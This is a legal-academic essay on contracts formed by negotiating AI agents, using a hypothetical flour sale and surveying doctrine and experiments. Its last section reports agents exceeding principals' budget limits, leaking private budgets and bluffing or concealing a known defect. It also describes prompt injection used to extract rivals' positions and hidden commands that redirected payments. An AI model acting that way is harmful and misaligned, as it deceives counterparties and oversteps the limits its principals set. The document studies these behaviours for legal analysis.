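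Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also offer four ways for a user to disown an unexpected outcome. Under the first and simplest, the user isn't bound. Under the second, the user must object promptly and the two sides review what happened, but the user is freed only if the other side agrees, so Ana could hold the mill to its $8 offer. The third frees the user but requires it to say promptly whether it accepts or rejects the outcome, and doesn't specify what happens if it fails to do so. The fourth also requires prompt notice, and a user who doesn't give it stays bound.

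None of the four versions requires that the other side knew or should have known about the problem, although the drafters set out to reflect the Model Law. They are therefore easier to apply than Article 8, because nobody has to prove what anyone knew, but they also move risk onto the party who did nothing wrong. Where the terms leave the choice entirely to the user, a buyer could keep an unexpected bargain and reject an unexpected loss. The version that binds a user who stays silent is the safest of the four, since the mill at least finds out quickly whether it has a sale.

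### The American rule for errors

Section 10 of the American statute on electronic transactions lets a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent escape the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose Ana herself types "200 tons" instead of 20 on the mill's ordering page, which has no confirmation screen. She can cancel if she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the flour and hasn't used any of it.

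If Ana's agent mistakenly writes "200 tons" to the mill's agent, she can't use this rule to get out of the deal. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained in the official comment that the rule covers only human error, and that a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error". One reason it gave for protecting people was that a machine may ship the goods before anyone can correct the order. That can happen just as easily when another machine placed the order.

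Another part of section 10 does apply between two machines. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can escape an error the other would have caught by following it. Ana and the mill could agree that her agent will state every quantity twice and the mill's agent will query any order more than three times her usual size. If the mill's agent skipped its check and accepted 200 tons, Ana could cancel. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

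In the United States, the rule is section 153 of the Restatement, which Dhanoa sets out in full. It is more generous to the mistaken party than the Singapore rule. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract, which needn't be a term, and must seriously upset the agreed exchange. The mistaken party can then cancel if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. It can also cancel if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, even if the other side knew nothing. Quoine's two customers would have had a better chance under this rule, since they clearly assumed that the trading platform was working.

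The mistaken buyers could still have lost under section 154, which denies relief to a party who bears the risk of the mistake. A party can take on that risk by going ahead despite knowing that its information is limited. Dhanoa argues that Quoine did this by running an exchange with no working alert, no price limits and no pause when orders ran out. But the buyers were Quoine's customers, and Quoine's failures don't show that its customers accepted the risk.

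If courts applied section 154 strictly, people who use AI agents would get little relief. Ana knows that she hasn't read her agent's messages and lets it buy flour anyway. A court could reasonably hold that she accepted the risk of a poor price, but not the risk of an order for ten times the flour she asked for.

### When an AI agent works out what the other side meant

To show how literally computers follow instructions, Dhanoa describes a programmer whose spouse asks for a loaf of bread and adds, "If they have eggs, pick up a dozen." The programmer comes home with thirteen loaves. A language model would almost certainly buy the eggs, because these models are good at inferring what people mean. They can also infer what the other side of a deal means by its messages.

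In one version, Ana's bakeries are in Ohio and her agent mentions that they weigh everything in kilograms. While the mill's owner is asleep, the mill's agent infers that Ana means metric tonnes and accepts "20 tons" without asking.

A lot depends on whether the mill "knew" what she meant. If it merely had reason to know, section 201 leaves the two sides without an agreed unit, as before. If it actually knew, and she didn't know what the mill meant, her meaning governs and the mill owes her 20,000 kg.

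*Quoine* doesn't settle this. The majority would look for a person who knew, and there isn't one. Mance would consider what the owner would have realised on reading the messages, which avoids the question of what the software knew.

There's a strong case for treating the agent's inference as the mill's knowledge. If a human sales clerk had drawn the same conclusion and kept quiet, the mill could hardly defend itself by saying that its owner didn't know. Replacing the clerk with software shouldn't improve the mill's position. How the mill found out doesn't matter much either. Mance gives the example of a seller who learns what a buyer thinks the contract means by reading a paper on the buyer's desk without permission. That seller can't enforce the contract as written, and an inference from messages the buyer chose to send is a far more legitimate source of knowledge.

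The argument against treating an inference as knowledge is that a model may produce several guesses about Ana's meaning, and a different set if someone runs it again. Suppose the mill's agent had put the chance that she meant metric tonnes at 60%. A careful clerk with that doubt would have asked, but most people wouldn't say the clerk *knew*. The Singapore Court of Appeal lets judges find actual knowledge when a party was "probably aware" of a mistake, but "probably" there describes how sure the judge must be that the party was aware. It doesn't turn awareness of a 60% chance into knowledge.

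Counting inferences could also reward the wrong people. Ana could have made her meaning clear by writing "20,000 kg". But if the mill pays for an agent that is good at inferring what people mean, it takes on a duty to protect her from her own vagueness, while a rival with a less perceptive agent doesn't. Sellers might respond by buying less perceptive agents, or by instructing perceptive ones not to think about what buyers mean. Buyers might drop hints on purpose, then wait until they know which meaning is worth more before deciding whether to rely on them.

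The objective test covers agents that fail to notice an obvious mistake. A reasonable trader who read the remark about kilograms would have noticed the problem, so the mill had reason to know of it, whatever software it used. Telling an agent not to notice such things would look like shutting one's eyes to the obvious.

The case is harder when the mill's agent draws an inference that no human trader would have drawn. Suppose Ana's agent never mentioned kilograms, but the mill's agent worked out from her phrasing, her delivery sizes and the rounding of her figures that she must be thinking in metric tonnes. The mill had no reason to know this in the ordinary sense. If the inference counts, better AI does shrink the protection that plain words give the mill, because a sale that would have been safe with a human clerk becomes open to challenge.

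The loss is limited, because only inferences about *terms* matter. As in the case of the oats, the mill can still hold Ana to the deal even if its agent infers that she is desperate for flour, has a ceiling of about $15,000 or has misjudged next month's demand. The mill's right to enforce the deal is at risk only if the agent concluded that she understood the terms differently. Holding Ana to the plain words protects the mill's reliance on them, and an agent that went ahead after reaching that conclusion wasn't relying on them.

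The fairest rule would treat the agent's definite conclusion as the mill's knowledge if the agent reached it before the deal and acted on it, for example by avoiding the word "kilogram" from then on. A passing guess would count only if a reasonable trader would have followed it up. But Ana would have to prove what the agent concluded, and most of the evidence would be in the mill's records.

This rule gives an odd result when both agents are good at working out what the other side means. If Ana's agent also worked out that the mill meant short tons and said nothing, both sides knew of the mismatch, so under section 201 neither meaning governs and there may be no contract. Two less perceptive agents could at least have left Ana with an ordinary Ohio purchase of 20 short tons.

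## Whether words exchanged by two machines mean anything

The rules on meaning and mistake assume that "20 tons at $800" means something when one program writes it and another accepts it. Toomey, who teaches contracts at the University of Iowa, doubts this. He also thinks a court has no reason to enforce a deal between two programs unless some person's intention lies behind it. He uses such deals to argue against the objective theory of contract, saying that outward signs were never what made an agreement binding. Ana might be able to use this argument, since nobody intended the particular messages that committed her to $16,000.

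### Two models and a thousand widgets

In Toomey's example, which Hoffman retells, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. Nobody asked either model to trade or expects to receive any widgets.

If outward signs alone make a contract, these two messages make one, because a reasonable onlooker would take them for an offer and an acceptance. A court would then have to order somebody to hand over the widgets, and the state would enforce the order. Toomey calls this "rather profoundly out to lunch".

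Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could itself be a party to a contract. A machine passes the Turing test if a person exchanging text with it and with a human can't reliably tell which is which. Linarelli thinks the objective theory of contract already contains such a test, since courts look at what the parties said and did. Acting as if one intends to contract would then be enough. Linarelli quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote that the usual meaning of a party's words binds that party even if twenty bishops prove he meant something else, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar.

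Toomey's next premise is that the widget messages may have no meaning. On one prominent view in the philosophy of language, words mean what a speaker is trying to get across, and a language model isn't trying to get anything across. Other philosophers think a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning whoever produced it. But according to Toomey, even they accept that a string of words is a communication only if there is an intention somewhere behind it. If clouds happened to spell out "If you build it, he will come", the words would not be a communication.

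Toomey then argues that even if the messages had meaning, a court would have no reason to act. He thinks the usual justifications for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, all depend on what goes on in people's minds. By that reasoning they don't apply to the two models, which made no choice and won't be disappointed if the widgets don't arrive.

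He concludes that the strong form of the objective theory is false, because it requires courts to enforce something they have no reason to enforce. This conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about meaning, since courts would still have no reason to enforce the widget messages even if they meant exactly what they appear to mean.

Toomey keeps the objective theory but, following Lawrence Solan, treats it as a rule of evidence. On this reading, courts want to enforce what people really agreed to, but they judge by outward signs because a party who regrets a deal has a motive to lie about what he was thinking. Zehmer, who said he had sold his farm as a joke, lost because the court had good reason not to trust his story.

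The twenty bishops are a problem for this reading. If courts were worried only about lies, twenty honest witnesses should be enough to free the mistaken party, but Hand wrote that they weren't. Solan's own account explains this better, because in it the rule also protects the listener who relied on the words. That reason is still about people's minds, so it fits Toomey's general view. But the objective theory is then more than a rule of evidence, because it can bind someone who has proved that he meant something else.

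A defender of the objective theory could also deny that the theory produces a widget contract. On Hoffman's reading of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the party seeking enforcement must have believed there was a deal, and here nobody did. If Hoffman is right, Toomey has refuted only Holmes's version of the theory, not the one courts apply. Toomey can welcome this reply, since it adds a mental state to the test.

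Another reply is that only legal persons can make contracts, so the widget exchange has no parties. Linarelli concedes that contract law may be unable to decide who counts as a person. The objective theory may have been a way to *prove* a contract, but Linarelli proposes using it to decide who can make one. Toomey's example shows why that step needs a separate argument.

### Hoffman's replies

Hoffman mostly agrees with Toomey about the theory. He objects that the widget example is nothing like the disputes that will reach a judge or arbitrator, which will have people and firms on both sides. A single failed purchase could involve the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the model's developer and the payment processor, all with money at stake.

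Hoffman's first reply relies on section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which forty-nine American states have adopted. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine, so the section addresses the premise about meaning. Toomey answers that this intention is a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman thinks the fiction is justified because it settles which human has to answer for an automated transaction.

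For judges, Hoffman's argument is the stronger one, because they have to apply the statute whatever they think of its philosophy. But the statute only attributes the messages to Ana and doesn't determine what they mean.

Toomey also accepts that people can agree to be bound by a machine's output. Suppose Ana and the mill's owner sign a contract under which a particular model sets the price of flour every Monday. A court that enforces Monday's price is enforcing their agreement, whether or not the model meant anything. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Linarelli cites a broader principle from another legal scholar, Bayern, that an agreement can give legal significance to almost any feature of any process. For example, two farmers can make a payment depend on rainfall.

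Incorporation by reference works well for a trading exchange whose members have all accepted its rules. Ana and the mill's owner never signed any such agreement, and each authorised an agent without authorising this deal. Hoffman expects most disputes to resemble theirs, and complains that Toomey simply assumes such disputes can be reduced to an agreement to accept a machine's output.

Toomey could reply that each principal, by sending software to bargain, tacitly agreed to accept the result. That is plausible if each knew the other might also be using software. But an agreement to be bound by an output has to include some way of reading it, just as the farmers need to know which rain gauge counts. Ana and the mill's owner never discussed how to read their agents' messages, so the only method they could both have expected was to give the words the meaning people in the flour trade would give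 them. If Toomey uses a tacit agreement to explain why Ana is bound, he therefore ends up close to the objective theory when he explains what she is bound to.

Hoffman's remaining reply is that there are reasons to enforce these deals. The supplier may already have shipped the goods. If every automated deal required an inquiry into who had really agreed to what, disputes would be slow and expensive. And if "my agent did it, not me" became a good defence, firms would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of the results. Hoffman notes that AI companies' terms of use already disclaim warranties, reliance and accuracy, and firms might disclaim assent next.

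Toomey can accept the point about reliance. He says contract law is about beliefs, and the mill's owner would lose money because people at the mill believed they had a sale. If he does accept it, the premise remains true of the widgets but has little bearing on the flour.

The point about abuse is harder for him. Suppose the agents agree on Sunday night, while Ana and the mill's owner are asleep, and nobody at the mill has relied on the order yet. If Ana could cancel freely until someone there woke up, she could have her agent place orders with ten mills every evening and keep whichever looked best in the morning. The reason for stopping her is that people would do this if the law allowed it, and that reason applies whatever she or the owner was thinking on Sunday night.

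Hoffman is less convincing when he compares Toomey's view with Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. Toomey doesn't think a language model can take on obligations, so he could hardly agree that an airline can shift its obligations to one.

### Intention as something courts assign

Gervais and Nay reject Toomey's starting point because they see intent as a legal tool rather than a description of someone's mind. In contract law, intent separates binding commitments from jokes and social arrangements. In criminal law, it helps determine how much blame a person deserves. A company has no mind, but it can be guilty of a crime that requires intent because courts attribute intent to it.

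On this account, a court does nothing unusual when it treats Ana as having intended her agent's purchase. Gervais and Nay want courts to trace the actions of AI systems back to identifiable people, without making the systems legal persons. Courts couldn't do this for the widgets, because nobody had set the models to trade.

But their examples support two different conclusions. Courts often *infer* intent from conduct because they can't observe it directly, which fits Toomey's view that the outward signs are evidence of something real. Courts *impute* intent when they assign it to someone who may not have had it, as they do with companies. Only imputation supports the claim that intent was a legal construction all along.

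Under contract law, if Ana and the mill's owner had both used "ton" to mean a 950 kg bag, that private meaning would bind them, which is hard to explain if only outward signs matter. But a reasonable deadline that neither party had in mind can bind them too. Hoffman judges Gervais and Nay "right some but not all the time", which seems fair.

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that present AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. They worry about areas such as copyright and criminal law, where liability can depend on intention. If a program does the harmful act, there may be no intention to find, and whoever used the program could escape liability. They propose that the law use objective standards, either by ascribing an intention to the actor or by ignoring intention and requiring a certain standard of conduct,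 usually reasonableness.

In the flour deal, ascribing an intention to Ana would mean treating her as having meant what her agent's words conveyed to a reasonable mill. Applying a standard of conduct would mean asking whether she or the mill was careless about the unit. Section 201 of the Restatement already contains a similar test, based on which side had reason to know the other's meaning.

But carelessness can only help a court choose between meanings that the parties already had. It can't supply one for "priority milling", which the two agents invented, because neither principal had thought about it. Ayres and Balkin mainly discuss harm, where the main task is to decide who is responsible. A court enforcing a contract also has to decide what someone promised. It would have to ascribe a meaning to an invented term, so their first approach is more useful here than their second.

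### Adopting words that nobody wrote

Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, shares Toomey's doubts about machine-made text but draws a different legal conclusion. A language model generates text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Mik argues that this isn't the same as using language in a particular transaction, because the model has learned how words relate to each other but not to the world. The result may be a "contractual deepfake", a document that looks like a contract but contradicts itself or doesn't suit the deal, such as a building contract with terms that belong in a ship charter.

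Yet Mik also explains that, under the objective theory, it doesn't matter where the text came from. If two people sign a document, a court will normally treat it as their agreement, whether a person or a computer wrote it. In Mik's view, the agreement creates the obligations and the document is only evidence of it, so a contract form that nobody has adopted creates no obligations.

This answers the cloud example well. If Ana and the mill's owner photographed a cloud that spelled out "20 tons at $800" and both signed the photograph, nobody would care that the cloud had meant nothing.

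But they didn't sign anything after their agents wrote the messages. If they adopted the words at all, they did so by setting up the agents, before there was any text to read. This matters less for "20 tons" because Ana typed that phrase herself and meant something definite by it, and her agent passed it on. "Priority milling" is much closer to the cloud. Toomey's doubts about meaning therefore have more force for terms that agents invent than for those they pass on.

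Mik also claims that language models can't reason and have no sense of context. The models' success at predicting hidden contract terms shows that this claim is out of date.

### Recovering a hidden clause

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), critics of using language models to interpret legal documents, argued in *Generative Misinterpretation* that any such method must give consistent results and measure what it is supposed to measure. They thought no experiment could show that a model's reading was correct, because there was no answer key for legal meaning.

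Arbel and Hoffman asked readers to predict contract terms hidden from them, then checked the predictions against the terms the parties had signed. For the main test, they took three contracts from court files and wrote a dispute for each that the hidden clause would settle. Readers chose among four possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models that each did the task 20 times.

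One contract was between a talent agency and a touring rapper. In the invented dispute, the rapper slips, is injured and cancels a show, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Only 32% of laypeople answered correctly, while the models did so more than 90% of the time. A dispute about a lawyer's fee was much easier, and 71% of laypeople answered it correctly.

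The lawyers did slightly better than the laypeople overall, but worse on the third contract. A tea company forecast that it would need an extra truckload of bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that 37.5% of lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of laypeople. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible and probably common arrangement, but not the one these parties had agreed on.

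The models made a similar mistake on the follow-up question, which asked what price the manufacturer could charge. Of the 84 runs in which a model correctly answered that the tea company must pay, none gave the right price, and 81 chose the price printed at the start of the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman also checked whether the models were using the contract or guessing what such contracts usually contain. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, and was 68% when they gave the models only the title. General knowledge was enough for the lawyer's fee and the bottles, where the models did as well without the contract as with it. For the rapper's contract, their accuracy without the text was barely above chance.

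They then tested the models on 119 more commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The models recovered the hidden term 87% of the time. They did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes, at 98%, and worst on clauses about covering the other side's losses, at 61%. Their 60% on unusual terms is still informative, because a model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero. (A model decided which terms were unusual, so Arbel and Hoffman treat that figure as suggestive.)

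All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. A court could therefore get the same answer from several models and still be wrong.

The experiment largely answers the critics' complaint about the missing answer key. Consistency is a harder problem. In a separate study, Jonathan Choi reworded legal questions many times to see whether models changed their answers. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Choi's numbers for GPT-4.1, an older model. In two of his five disputes, rewording reversed the model's verdict no more than 3% of the time, but in two others the verdict was close to 50-50. All five came from hard appeals, where a judge would most want help.

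Arbel and Hoffman explain the models' success by comparing a contract to a weak radio signal, which a good receiver can reconstruct because the message contains repetition. The clauses are connected. The price depends partly on who bears which risks, and those risks depend partly on when each side can withdraw. If a clause is missing, a reader who never met the parties can therefore use the other clauses to work out what they agreed.

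The results don't refute Toomey, because every contract in the experiment had people behind it. If anything, they fit his view that words are evidence of what people agreed. They show that a language model can interpret such evidence well, but they don't show whether a model's own output is evidence of anyone's agreement.

### When agents write the contract

Contracts that agents write may not leave the same traces, even if they are much longer than the flour deal. If the two agents had written 30 pages on delivery, storage and late payment, a model might predict a hidden clause very accurately, perhaps more accurately than in a contract written by lawyers. But the clauses could fit together because a similar model had written them all from the same general idea of a flour contract. In a contract that people negotiate, a high price next to a generous refund clause may show that the buyer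 paid for the right to return the goods. In the agents' contract, the same two clauses might appear together only because they often do in the training text. Predicting one from the other would then reveal nothing about what Ana or the mill wanted.

Hoffman accepts that the study doesn't extend straightforwardly to deals made only by AI. He thinks lawyers lack a way to discuss how to interpret contracts that don't rest on human, social understandings. He expects the problem to grow as models learn from text that other models wrote, but he thinks there are a few years left to work on it because the existing stock of human contracts is so large.

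The method can be a poor fit even for contracts between people. Arbel and Hoffman warn that models may miss the social context when the parties don't share the usual commercial vocabulary. In one of their examples, a Swiss buyer and a New York seller disputed whether "chicken" meant only young birds for broiling or also included older stewing fowl. A baker in Spain who buys from a mill in Kansas is in a similar position. For one-off deals like these, Arbel and Hoffman would let a court use a model only if the parties had agreed to it in a "Choice of Model" clause.

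Hoffman expects parties who use such a clause to run the draft through the chosen model before they sign, to see how it would fill each gap. If both sides see the prediction and are happy with it, they can leave the gap alone, and the model's answer becomes part of their deal by reference, which is the kind of arrangement Toomey accepts. But one side might dislike the prediction and keep quiet to avoid losing the deal. Enforcing the model's answer would then impose a term which that side had deliberately not agreed to, so a court would have to find out why the parties left the gap.

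AI agents could run this check on every order, and it might have shown them that nobody could tell what "priority milling" required. But if only the agents saw the prediction, neither Ana nor the mill's owner would have accepted it. Ana and the owner could solve this by choosing the model in advance and telling their agents to accept its reading of any unclear term. Each would then have decided how to settle unclear terms, even if neither read the contract.

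## What happens when AI agents bargain with each other: the experiments

If Ana's agent pays too much for flour, she loses money and the mill has no complaint. If the agent claims that she approved a price she has never seen, or agrees to terms it has misread, the mill may load a truck for a deal it can't rely on. In experiments, agents have often cost their principals money, and they mislead each other about prices almost routinely. There is much less evidence on whether two agents that reach a deal have agreed to the same thing.

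### Agents that break their limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested almost exactly the mistake that Ana's agent made. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over 50 real products, from electronics to real estate. The buyer's agent had instructions to accept nothing over its budget, and the seller's agent had instructions to accept nothing below the wholesale cost. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, with five budgets for each product, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

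| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Models overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, and Ana's budget was too low for 20 tons at the mill's ordinary price. An agent in that position should walk away or ask her, but some of these models were bad at walking away. Qwen2.5-7B in particular often kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks hit the 30-round limit. GPT-4o-mini's low figure makes it look slightly better than it was, because it closed fewer deals than most.

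All nine models are old by now. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models more reliably avoid contracts that lose their own side money. But in *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), which tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet still tried to accept some offers that would have left its side worse off, although it had information on what the goods were worth to that side. In one conversation between two Sonnet agents, a safeguard blocked the trade and both sides got nothing.

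A safeguard like that can move the harm to the other side. Without one, the loss usually falls on the principal whose agent broke the limit. If a spending control stops Ana's payment after her agent has written "Agreed", the mill thinks it has a sale and then doesn't get paid. A control that checks the price before the agent accepts would protect her without misleading the mill.

Agents also reveal information their principals want kept private. The buyers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards the budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't pay more than the list price, but agents in general bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly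 nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

A rival can also extract the information deliberately, as one entrant in the MIT competition did. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The March 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the count later passed 180,000.

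The entry "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that got rival agents to reveal their bargaining positions. When a rival then offered less than it had revealed it could offer, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It won more for its own side than any other entry, but the agents it dealt with rated the experience so poorly that it ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure, so it did not win the overall prize.

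If the mill's agent did this to Ana's agent, it would learn her $15,000 ceiling and could stop offering discounts once the price fell to that amount. But learning the ceiling could also hurt the mill, because under agency law a mill that knows Ana's real ceiling can't rely on her agent's apparent authority to go above it.

### A stronger model on the other side

Zhu and colleagues also measured what happens when one side has a much better model. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models as the weak ones. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with a weak agent took in 7% to 14% less. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect how agents haggle over real estate.

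Anthropic's test was more realistic because its agents traded things that people owned. In *Project Deal* (2026), which ran in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then haggled for them on Slack, with no human intervention, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

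Anthropic ran three more copies of the market for research only. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Across all 782 deals, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller was an Opus agent, and for $2.45 less when the buyer was. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

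The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their own results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading inexpensive things with colleagues, and a firm buying from a stranger might examine the price more carefully. But Ana would have the same difficulty as the volunteers, because she would never see the price a better agent could have got.

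It is less clear how far good instructions can make up for a weak model. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices or sell more. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), had employees at six offices trade books through agents, and repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. There too, the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

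In the MIT competition, by contrast, all the agents ran on the same model and still got very different results. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but won less in each one, while dominant agents won more when they reached a deal. The best all-round agent had instructions to plan carefully before negotiating and to keep the plan from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals.

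I don't think these results conflict, because the competitors had days to test and revise their instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of under ten minutes. The organisers had also chosen GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions closely.

Even strong models share some weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. When several businesses sent proposals, the customers' agents took the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second. An agent like that would usually buy Ana's flour from whichever mill answered first. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gains fell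 by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

None of this makes an agent's words less reliable to the other side. If a mill gets a good price from a buyer's weak agent, the terms of the sale are still what the mill thinks they are.

### What agents tell each other

Traders bluff about prices, and other traders are skeptical of what they hear. A false statement does more damage when the listener has good reason to act on it. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, counts false claims about one's own limits as lies, along with invented approvals (such as "my boss said X") and misstatements of fixed rules. If Ana's agent invents a $14,000 limit, the mill can still ask for more, but if the agent invents her approval of a $16,000 order, the mill may ship flour that she can refuse to pay for.

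Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured bluffing about price limits. They ran 320 negotiations over cheap household goods with each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained against a copy of itself. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and they varied who knew the other side's limit.

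GPT-5.2 then read each conversation alongside the true figures and scored the agents' honesty about their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true statements, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 complete openness. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model.

Most of the agents misled without stating anything plainly false. For example, a Sonnet seller that could have gone down to $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Some made false claims. One Opus seller said its minimum was about $1 higher than it really was, in a market where nothing was worth more than $5. Opus 4.7 had the lowest average score of the five models, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more honest. But GPT-5.2 graded its own conversations as well as its competitors', so small differences between companies don't prove much.

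The bluffing didn't lead to better deals. In theory, the side that knows both limits should get most of the gap between them, but here it got less than half. When only the Sonnet seller knew both limits, the buyer took 70% of the gap, because the seller lowered its price towards the buyer's low opening offers. *Evolving Deception*, a 2026 study of bidding agents, likewise found that agents given permission to deceive did so more but didn't win more bids.

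Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues at once. Agents that had information about the other side's preferences described those preferences accurately in their reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), but they didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. This complicates the question of what the mill "knew" about Ana's unit, because its agent could note that she thinks in kilograms and then bargain as if it hadn't.

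Commercial negotiating agents may be less honest than these general-purpose models, since their makers have a reason to train them for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for the share of the gap it won. The trained sellers pushed prices up by 35% to 47% of the gap, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid. When the same trained model played both sides, its messages stayed polite and bland while its offers went past the other side's limit, so a person reading only the messages would have noticed nothing wrong.

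A buyer can discount a bluff about price more easily than silence about a defect. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model that played the seller knew about a transmission fault that would lower the price and did not disclose it. A monitoring program flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. Some of this silence might be lawful between traders, as it was for the farmer who said nothing about his new oats, but a buyer who asked about the transmission and got a false answer would have a much stronger complaint.

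Agents also announce plans they don't follow. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about shared resources said they would do next with what they then did. The agents broke their word 44% of the time when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% of the time when the rules did. But an announcement in a game commits nobody, whereas people and payment systems carry out a deal after agents make it. The result therefore gives the mill more reason to doubt "we'll order again next month" than "Agreed, 20 tons".

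Agents sometimes make false statements that serve no purpose. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed its late reply on being busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, but an agent could also make up something that matters to a deal, such as a delivery date.

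The harm from false statements also depends on the agent that reads them. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden commands. A principal with a weak agent is therefore more likely to be deceived as well as to overpay.

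### Whether both sides leave with the same deal

Ana and the mill disagree about which kind of ton she bought, and most of these experiments couldn't have produced that dispute. Zhu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read each conversation and decide whether there was a deal and at what price, so one interpretation applied to both sides. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations, a deal happened automatically once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, and the final price was halfway between the two. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace sent numbered proposals that listed items, quantities and prices, and a customer's agent accepted one by making a payment that cited its number. A proposal like that would have recorded Ana's 20 tons and the price, but could still have omitted which kind of ton she was buying.

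Project Deal came closest to testing this, because the agents made their deals in ordinary language and people then had to carry them out. Anthropic mentions no dispute over what any deal covered. The day out with the dog, which left more room for confusion than a sale, also went ahead. But most deals were for a single object that its owner could bring to the office, and a description like "19 ping pong balls" leaves little to interpret. The participants were also colleagues, who had good reasons not to argue over a $12 purchase.

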